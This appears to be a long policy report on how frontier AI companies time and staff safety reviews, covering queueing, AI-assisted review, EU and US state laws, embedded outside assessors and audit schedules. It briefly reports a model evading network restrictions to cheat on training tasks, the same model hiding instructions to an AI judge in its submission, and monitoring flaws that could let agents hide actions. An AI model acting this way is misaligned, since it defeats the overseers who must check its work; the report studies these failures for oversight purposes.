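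At least five weeks passed between the start of internal use and the publication of the system card, so the full assessment had far longer than a day. It took many hundreds of hours of expert time. Even so, Anthropic disclosed that late in the process it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities, and it was not confident that it had found all such problems.

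### What companies say about speed

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the work. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. This argument has some merit, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and a shorter review that runs more tests may well find more of the problems those tests were designed to find.

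Faster testing does less to address the concern of the tester who said that some of GPT-4's dangers took two months to appear. One anonymous person's recollection is thin evidence, but Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is similar. In both cases, people needed time with the model to find something they had not known to look for, and running the existing tests faster does not give them that time.

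Expensive studies also seem to be cut back first. OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models specially trained for misuse, for example on virology data. Such testing requires outside experts, new datasets, engineers and computing power. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, included a result from such testing only for GPT-4o.

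OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for this kind of training and that it was confident its methods were the best available. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, thought leaving the tests out could cause developers to underestimate the worst risks. A reviewer can't settle this disagreement from the automated scores, because it is about what the model could do after an attacker had trained it further.

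By November 2026, OpenAI had acknowledged that its new safety cases and its demand for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training were slowing its releases. It has not published how long its reviews took before and after these changes, so outsiders can't tell how much time the new requirements add or who gets to use that time.

### Why a busy review body slows down

Even if every review is short, a new case may have to wait while reviewers finish earlier ones. The wait grows sharply as the review body approaches full capacity.

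The simplest model of a single queue gives the average time from a case's arrival to its completion:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of reviews a body could finish in a month if it always had work, and arrivals are the number of cases that come in each month. A body with a capacity of 10 reviews a month spends an average of three days on each. If 5 cases arrive a month, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is one fifth of a month, or about 6 days. If 9 arrive, it is a month.

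| Cases arriving each month | Average days from arrival to decision | Of which waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 15 | 12 |
| 9 | 30 | 27 |
| 9.5 | 60 | 57 |

If *a* cases arrive each month and each stays in the system for an average of *T* months, then on average *a* × *T* cases are in the system at any moment. A new case has to wait for those to finish and then go through its own review. If reviewers can handle *c* cases a month, each review takes 1/*c* of a month, so *T* = (*aT* + 1)/*c*, which rearranges to the formula *T* = 1/(*c* − *a*).

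The result assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of one another, and that many reviews are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that the body handles one case at a time in order of arrival, that nobody withdraws a case, and that the pattern lasts long enough for the averages to settle.

Real review bodies break most of these assumptions. If every review took exactly three days, the average at 9 arrivals would fall from 30 days to about 16.5. Spacing out launches would shorten it further, while rushing out several models in answer to a rival would lengthen it. The shape of the curve matters more than the exact figures. A body that is busy 90% of the time has very little capacity for unexpected work, though a manager might see the other 10% as waste.

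When reviewers are near capacity, small changes in capacity or workload have large effects on the average time per case. Raising capacity from 10 to 11 reviews a month, with 9 arrivals, would halve that time to 15 days. Diverting 4 of the 9 cases to automated tests would cut it to 6 days. This is the strongest practical argument for sorting cases by importance. It also explains why people are tempted to call an update minor when the queue is long.

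New safety rules can overload existing reviewers. OpenAI now requires one review before internal use and another before release. If a body that can finish 10 reviews a month had to review each of 5 new models a month twice instead of once, it would have no spare capacity, and the backlog would keep growing because reviews don't arrive or finish at a steady rate. The second review would probably be shorter, so the real effect would be milder, but a company that adds a stage without adding reviewers should expect delays.

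At OpenAI, having too many cases for the Safety Advisory Group to review might never visibly delay a release, because the chief executive can decide without the group and launch dates are hard to move. The group may instead spend one day on a review that needs three. Checking whether a review body has enough people therefore requires knowing how many hours its members spent on each case, as well as how many days the case was open.

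### AI as a reviewer

Companies can increase review capacity by having AI models do some of the work, as Anthropic already does. For Mythos Preview, it sampled several hundred thousand records of the model's behaviour during training. Tools powered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised each record and rated how surprising or concerning the behaviour was. Researchers then read the summaries and some of the original records.

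People could not have reviewed all 300,000 records alone, since at five minutes each the work would take one person more than 12 years full-time. The review also found that the model sometimes got around network restrictions during training to download data that helped it cheat on a task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of training episodes, or roughly 30 in a sample of 300,000. A researcher reading a few hundred records would probably have seen no cases of this.

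An AI reader can be fooled, and the model under review sometimes tries to fool it. During early internal use, an AI judge repeatedly rejected a version of Mythos Preview's work on a coding task, and the model then tried to hide instructions to the judge in its submission. Anthropic counted fewer than ten such attempts, thought this one very unlikely to work on most models, and saw none from the final version. A more capable model might make a better attempt, so people still need to read some of the records that the AI reader rated as harmless.

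In May 2025 National Public Radio, citing internal documents, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of changes to its consumer products. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of risks and conditions to meet before launch. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most changes.

Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. According to the report, however, it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety. These reviews covered features in apps such as Instagram, so they are little evidence of how well AI could judge a frontier model. At Meta, the product team's answers determine whether a change counts as low-risk, so a team that misunderstands its own change can get a quick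 approval. Automated review of frontier models would have the same weakness.

Judging whether a safety argument is good is harder than reading records or sorting questionnaires. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on a task closer to that kind of judgment. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety research, asked experienced researchers to score them, and kept 92 pairs in which the researchers had a clear preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' choice in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

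With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance. Almost all the other models were statistically hard to tell from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Finding flaws in a safety case is a different task from choosing a promising research proposal, and a model might be better at it. But these results give a company no good reason to let AI make the recommendation.

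*TASTE* also reports how often human researchers agreed with one another when judging proposals. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed only about 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about, and it reached 77% only after close calls were removed. Some of the early disagreement came from misreading. A review body that collects votes by email to save time may therefore lose much of the value of having several members.

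Many AI models also change their answer when two options swap places, according to *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tested 14 models on 502 questions about research and engineering choices. The test therefore asked each question in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. A model that always prefers the first option scores zero under this rule, but could score 50% if each question were asked in only one order. A company that asks an AI model whether to release or delay a model should at least ask twice, with the options reversed the second time.

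Some checks need little judgement, such as whether a system card's summary matches its main text. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the joint system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, because the summary had rated alignment risk "low" while the main text rated it "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). An AI model could compare every claim in a summary with the main text, and a person could confirm each mismatch in seconds.

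If help of this kind cut the average review from three days to two, the body in the queue example could finish 15 reviews a month instead of 10. With 9 cases arriving each month, the average time from submission to decision would fall from 30 days to 5. If the company then sent its reviewers 14 cases a month, the average would return to 30 days.

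## What laws, government testers and outside assessors require

Companies choose most of their own review dates and can change them. Laws in the European Union and California set some fixed deadlines, mainly for submitting reports and disclosing incidents. Government testers and outside assessors mostly get access by agreement, so what they see depends largely on the developer.

### The EU's Code of Practice

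The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that summer, so it had to show its compliance by other means.

The Code asks signatories to divide responsibility for the largest risks among four roles. A supervisory body, such as a board committee, oversees how the company handles these risks. Executives are responsible for the risks in the work they run. Someone not involved in the executives' business decisions, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and an auditor checks that the arrangement works. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI gives the oversight role to the directors of its Irish company and refers readers to its 2025 framework for more detail.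 That framework describes an advisory group and a decision-maker, which do not correspond exactly to the Code's four roles.

A signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time it puts a new model on the EU market. If it is acting in good faith, it may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim one on time. The signatory must explain in the report why it accepts the model's remaining risk, so in practice reviewers need to reach a view and write down their reasons by about launch day.

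OpenAI's legal document also covers the risk of far smaller disasters than its 2025 framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. It adds harmful manipulation, such as interference in an election, though OpenAI calls its approach to this exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it. Reviewers who worked only from the 2025 framework could miss a danger that the company must assess by law.

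OpenAI lists three cases in which its six-monthly check of the reports on its most capable models will not lead to an update:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code, which compares it with a model that has already had a full assessment

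The second exception could matter a good deal at a company that releases models often. If a better model is always a few weeks away, an older model that thousands of businesses still use might never get a scheduled update, though a material change in its risk would still require an update.

OpenAI assesses the whole framework at least every 12 months. If staff find that the company has not followed it, they must draft a plan to correct this. OpenAI sends material changes to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish directors, and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days.

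The Code gives a company two days to make a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. In its framework, OpenAI commits only to reporting "within the required deadlines" and doesn't give these numbers.

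Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the Act's duties on these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model. It uses these powers after a model reaches the market, so a company does not need the AI Office's consent to launch.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it.

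California requires large developers to have a framework that explains how they review their risk assessments when deciding to release a model or use one extensively inside the company. The state does not specify who must take part in the review or how long it must last, so a developer could comply by describing a single executive who reads a summary.

SB 53 goes further than most company policies on internal use. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. The public does not see these summaries. This is probably the law's most useful deadline for a review body, because it applies whether or not the developer plans a release.

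Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

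On a plain reading of California's SB 53, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face might not have been reportable. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the models were taking part in cybersecurity tests. A lawyer could argue either way about whether those tests were designed to elicit an escape. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concludes that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

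The Carnegie report says SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and empowers public bodies to check their claims. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has responded with a separate legal document, a Frontier Compliance Framework that sits alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The thezvi post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* treats this as a sign that a company will prepare one submission for the law and another "for real". A more charitable explanation is Anthropic's stated wish to keep its own policy focused on catastrophic risks instead of expanding it to cover every legal duty. Either way, a regulator who reads only the legal document may not learn how the company makes its decisions.

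New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so developers must publish frameworks and regularly summarise the risks from internal use of their models. It is stricter than California's law on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Illinois has passed a similar law.

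| Regime | At release | On a schedule | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Model Report to the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Decision on updating reports for the most capable models every six months; framework assessment every 12 months | First report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm; updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of the incident being resolved |
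| California, SB 53 | Public report by release | Framework review every year; changes published within 30 days; summary of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Public report by release | Framework review every year; regular summaries of risks from internal use | 72 hours |
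| US federal framework, voluntary | Government access up to 30 days before release | None published | None published |
| UK AI Security Institute, voluntary | Testing by agreement, with no fixed date | None | None |

Suppose a company's agents break into another firm's systems on 1 March, and the company learns of it on 6 March. If the event met each regime's definition, the company would owe New York a report by 9 March, the AI Office by 11 March and California by 21 March. If the company had noticed the attack on the day it happened, every deadline would fall five days earlier. A company can therefore report later without breaking any of these rules if it is slow to notice an attack, as OpenAI was in July.

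### Access before release in the United States

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company could still take part by handing over a model two days before launch.

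If government testers needed a full 30 days with a finished model, testing would take up more than half of the 48 days between Anthropic's latest releases. A company would then have to run its own review at the same time, give the government an earlier version, or release less often. Testing an earlier version would save the most time, but the government would not have tested the model that people use.

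The arrangement has been less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the arrangement amounts to a licensing system. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that officials would not disclose how the framework operates.

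A company planning a release therefore faces an approval step with no published criteria or deadline. Its review body can prepare for tests, but not easily for an export order. The company could reasonably respond by contacting officials earlier and leaving extra time before the launch date, which might also give its own reviewers longer to work.

The White House followed in September with its one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (2026) lists signatories from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator.

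The fourth layer could change how information reaches directors. Under the Accord, a board committee would hear from the outside evaluator as well as from staff, and would be responsible for making sure problems are fixed. But nobody can enforce the Accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) notes that the Accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could comply using very different audits.

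### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests models by agreement with their developers. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release.

FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the UK and US AI safety institutes ran their first joint test in 2024, on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. They tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get past its refusals. The model completed 90% of cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. It did worse than human experts on biology research questions, but beat them on some when it had bioinformatics tools.

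A report on the model without those tools would have been reassuring and accurate, but incomplete. The testers also got answers that Anthropic's safeguards should have prevented. They published these results in November, about four weeks after the model's release. Anthropic presumably saw them earlier, but outsiders could not use them to argue for or against the launch.

### No regulator runs a release board

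The AI Office, California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's new office receive reports and, in some cases, can investigate or penalise a company. The British institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models. None of these bodies has a standing board that votes on each frontier release. The United States comes closest in practice, because officials have held models back, but they have not described any body that makes these decisions. According to Hindustan Times, President Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not explain who would sit on it or how it would work.

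Amodei's June 2026 proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* would move closer to such a board. He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants a qualified third party to test every model above a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers could belong to a public agency or to private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

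Amodei would let a government hold back a model only for the four named risks, and he asks for protections against political favouritism. Both limits seem sensible, since a government can also use this power to pressure a company it dislikes.

### Assessors inside the companies

Amodei called in September 2026 for every frontier company to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. An ordinary outside tester gets a model for a few days, while an embedded assessor could find out whether staff had ignored an alert the previous week.

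Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most extensive so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from October, describes six METR employees with company hardware, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the design could leak because METR's staff may also work with other companies, but it tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason.

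Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance. METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers. The six-person METR team works separately from the rest of METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents the team from asking those colleagues whether a finding looks normal.

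OpenAI divided its assessment among four organisations in November. ITPro reports that Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI runs after training, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish.

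Apollo's access to OpenAI is narrow, covering only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable. Six Apollo staff will spend four months on the work and publish two reports, according to thezvi. OpenAI can ask them to leave out confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how the omission makes the conclusions harder to judge.

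OpenAI had planned to replace GPT-6 Astra within two months, so after four months Apollo may be publishing findings about a model that OpenAI has already replaced. The findings could still be useful if they concern the monitoring system or the training method, since OpenAI is likely to reuse both.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, contrasts these terms with the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, notes that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

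That last rule is probably the most harmful. Staff can already report concerns internally, so an employee who approaches an outsider may well have lost confidence in the internal channels. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. This reply is fair but incomplete, because assessors have to know which employees to ask for.

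| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | One researcher each, for three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Broad summary, with redactions they could not disclose |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six staff | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
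| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not specified | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from late 2026 | Six staff for four months | Agreed claims and models; approved employees | Two reports; Apollo can explain the effect of redactions |
| Reviewer of an Anthropic Risk Report | 30 days | Whole report, except where the law prevents it | Public comments, without confidential details |

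Both companies choose their own assessors, and a company that dislikes a report can presumably decline to renew the arrangement. CNA reports that both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any limits on access. METR's own arrangement at Anthropic seems to come closest to meeting these requests, of those in the table.

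### What outsiders found that staff had missed

The best evidence for outside assessment comes from the pilot at OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. Another might have let agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, bypass security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

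A gap in monitoring weakens every safety argument that depends on monitoring. Suppose reviewers approved internal use of a model because monitors caught 95% of staged misbehaviour. That figure would cover only the actions the monitors could see. If an agent could hide half of its actions, the monitors would catch only about 48% of its misbehaviour, and the test results would not show this.

Two outsiders found these flaws in three weeks, working under escort on machines that could not leave the building. OpenAI's own engineers knew the system far better, but they were expanding it during those weeks, which left them less time to attack it. The assessors examined the system as it stood on 21 July, so staff might soon have fixed some of the flaws anyway.

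OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, so outsiders cannot judge how easily an agent could have used the main exploit or whether any agent did.

Assessors also tell the public things that staff already know. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development. The report raised concerns among researchers about how close companies are to automating the work. Anthropic's own researchers presumably already knew how much the company used AI. Such a report adds little to an internal review, though it may make it harder for a company's leaders to ignore the review's findings.

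### Anthropic's 30-day external review

Anthropic's policy requires it to share a Risk Report with one or more external reviewers within a week of sending it to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to ask the reviewers for public comments within 30 days. Those comments could therefore appear up to 37 days after the directors receive the report, by which time the executives will normally have approved it and settled the plans that depend on it. Anthropic says it will try to move the external review ahead of the Board's.

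The review is mandatory only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the report is redacted so heavily that outside readers could not tell whether they agreed with its conclusions. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

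A report on a very dangerous model needs no external review if Anthropic publishes nearly all of it. This makes some sense, since anyone can then criticise it. But public readers cannot put follow-up questions to the people who wrote the report, whereas Anthropic expects to answer questions from its official reviewers. The Trust can also request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, which may be more useful because it does not depend on a threshold.

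Reviewers must know how safety tests can mislead and be free to speak candidly. Anthropic rules out teams whose success depends entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the organisation nor the people doing the review can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The ban on financial interests became harder to apply when Anthropic's shares began trading in November. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes, so a reviewer with an ordinary pension fund may now own a little of it.

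Reviewers assess the report's reasoning, identify any claims they dispute, recommend ways to reduce the risk and judge whether the redactions were justified. They can also publish criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review. If a reviewer disagrees with a decision, the policy does not require Anthropic to change it or even to reply. A reviewer's objection would matter mainly because it could embarrass the company, and because employees might take it more seriously than a colleague's.

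### Amodei's proposed waiting period

In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation. One would limit how fast AI can help build its successors by making companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own 14-day rule is a shorter, voluntary version.

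The wait applies to research and would not by itself delay a release. In principle, a company could sell a model to the public while its own capabilities researchers were still waiting to use it. Unless Congress closed this gap, a rival might then buy access and use the model for its own research.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The rule would delay research only slightly while AI adds little to it, and more as each generation of models speeds it up. If a new model made researchers 20% faster, they would do as much in 60 days with the old model as in 50 days with the new one, so the company would lose 10 days. If the new model doubled their speed, the company would lose 30 days.

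The main dispute is whether a waiting period would delay AI progress enough. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the rule using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the last approved model, which is only slightly worse. If the effect grew roughly in proportion, a 90-day wait would add about six months, still well short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

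The exact figures depend on a model of events that nobody has observed, and they would change if the model assumed slower progress. The reasoning behind them is more reliable, because a rule that leaves researchers a nearly equal substitute cannot hold them back for long. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI reached a similar view without using the model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

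Other critics think the problem is that the delay would apply in only one country, not its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China did not adopt a similar delay, a four-month wait would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead.

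Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, object to regulating models one at a time. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies might carry on dangerously with official approval. This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan to test models and block the unsafe ones, but less of a problem for a fixed wait, which takes effect without anyone judging the model. But an agency that could extend the wait would face the same problem, because it would need a reason to extend it.

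The objection from industry is that the agency would have too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker also reports his fear that large companies would write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei wants to limit blocking powers to four named risks, which partly answers the first complaint. The second is weaker than it sounds because a start-up that does not train frontier models would have nothing to wait for, though the complaint would apply to a company trying to catch up.

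Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will push for its proposals. According to Common Dreams, he said the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now wants states to remain largely free to pass stronger rules. Bullock suggests writing the strong federal bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

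## Whether more frequent review finds more safety problems

Nobody seems to have published a study that relates how often an AI company's reviewers meet to how many safety problems they find. Such a study would need the dates of the meetings, which companies don't publish, and a count of the problems reviewers missed, which nobody has. There are also too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison between them to mean much. The best substitutes are one company's account of its own testing schedule, some work on AI audits, and research on shuttle flights, company boards, banks, factories and medicines.

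### Anthropic's three-day overrun

The closest AI case is Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance, after a year under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That version required new evaluations every three months, and Anthropic disclosed that staff had finished the latest round three days late. They had used the extra days to improve their elicitation, which the company thought made the evaluations better. Anthropic then doubled the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

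The change halved the number of rounds, from four a year to two. The three-day overrun was about 3% of the three-month interval, so a short grace period would have covered it and kept four rounds a year. A longer interval makes more sense if staff had rushed every round, but Anthropic did not publish how long they spent on each.

Other shortfalls had little to do with scheduling, and running the tests more often would not have fixed them. Some evaluations lacked standard elicitation techniques. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to show the safety margin the policy required, a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scaling, because they had no way to predict it confidently.

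In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic concluded that every shortfall posed minimal risk, partly because its test results still left its models far enough from the danger thresholds. This was Anthropic's assessment of its own work. None of the testing rounds found a model that had crossed a threshold, so they can't show whether testing every three months catches more problems than testing every six. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now allows three to six months between Risk Reports, a range that spans the old and new testing intervals.

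### Repeated audits and known schedules

Software audits come closer to a controlled test of repeated review. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), researchers had two AI models search for flaws in code written in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, and ran each set-up three times. Across 24 audits, the models found 51 distinct flaws that were not publicly known. Fifteen appeared in only one audit, and 14 appeared in at least half. Three runs of the same set-up had at most half of their combined findings in common, and in the worst set-up they had no new flaws in common.

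The researchers suggest that a budget is better spent on repeating an audit than on lengthening it, though they did not test this. None of the audits used up its budget, so a larger one would probably have changed little. The more capable model's audits cost about $10 each and took 11 to 43 minutes, so repeating them is cheap.

Repeating a review helps only if the second one misses different problems from the first. Two reviews that each catch 60% of problems will together catch 84% if their misses are unrelated, but only 60% if they miss the same things. The models in the Rust experiment started afresh each time, whereas a safety committee that meets every month has much the same members, reads reports from the same testers and remembers what it decided last time. Showing the evidence to a second group that doesn't know the first group's view would probably add more than another meeting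 of the first group.

The number of checks needed also depends on how common the problem is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people still understand the research that AI systems help to produce. If 25% of the work would fail such a check, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance. Reaching 99% would then take 90 audits, or 459 if only 1% would fail.

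These figures are calculated on the assumption that one failure doesn't make another more likely, but they still show why extra random checks are a poor way to find rare problems. The worst behaviour Anthropic saw in Mythos Preview occurred in far fewer than 1% of its outputs. Under the same proposal, auditors would look for warning signs when failure rates are low, instead of relying on chance.

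A company that knows when it will be audited can behave well only at those times. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a firm that reports a figure to an auditor over 12 rounds. In one version, the auditor checks every third round and the firm knows it. The firm reports honestly in those four rounds and adds five percentage points to the figure in the other eight. The auditor never sees a discrepancy, so a rule that increases audits after a suspicious result also fails.

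The firm loses this advantage when the auditor picks the rounds at random and keeps the choice private. If the firm exaggerated in only three rounds, four random audits would have about a 75% chance of including at least one of them.

Burnat and Davidson also show that auditing every round is not enough if each audit uses too few cases. Their auditor allows for sampling error, so the tolerance widens as the sample shrinks. For a reported rate of 40%, the tolerance is about three percentage points with 1,000 cases and nearly ten with 100. A firm that cut its sample to 100 could exaggerate by five points in all 12 rounds and pass every audit. The study simulated online platforms, using scripted firms and no real company data, so it shows one way an audit schedule can fail but doesn't estimate how often that happens.

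Proposals for auditing AI companies rely on similar reasoning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) favours assessments on fixed dates, with others triggered by events in between, and warns that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to curate documents or influence staff. Letting the company choose the dates may be worse, because *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) identifies a risk that it might commission a review only when it expects to do well.

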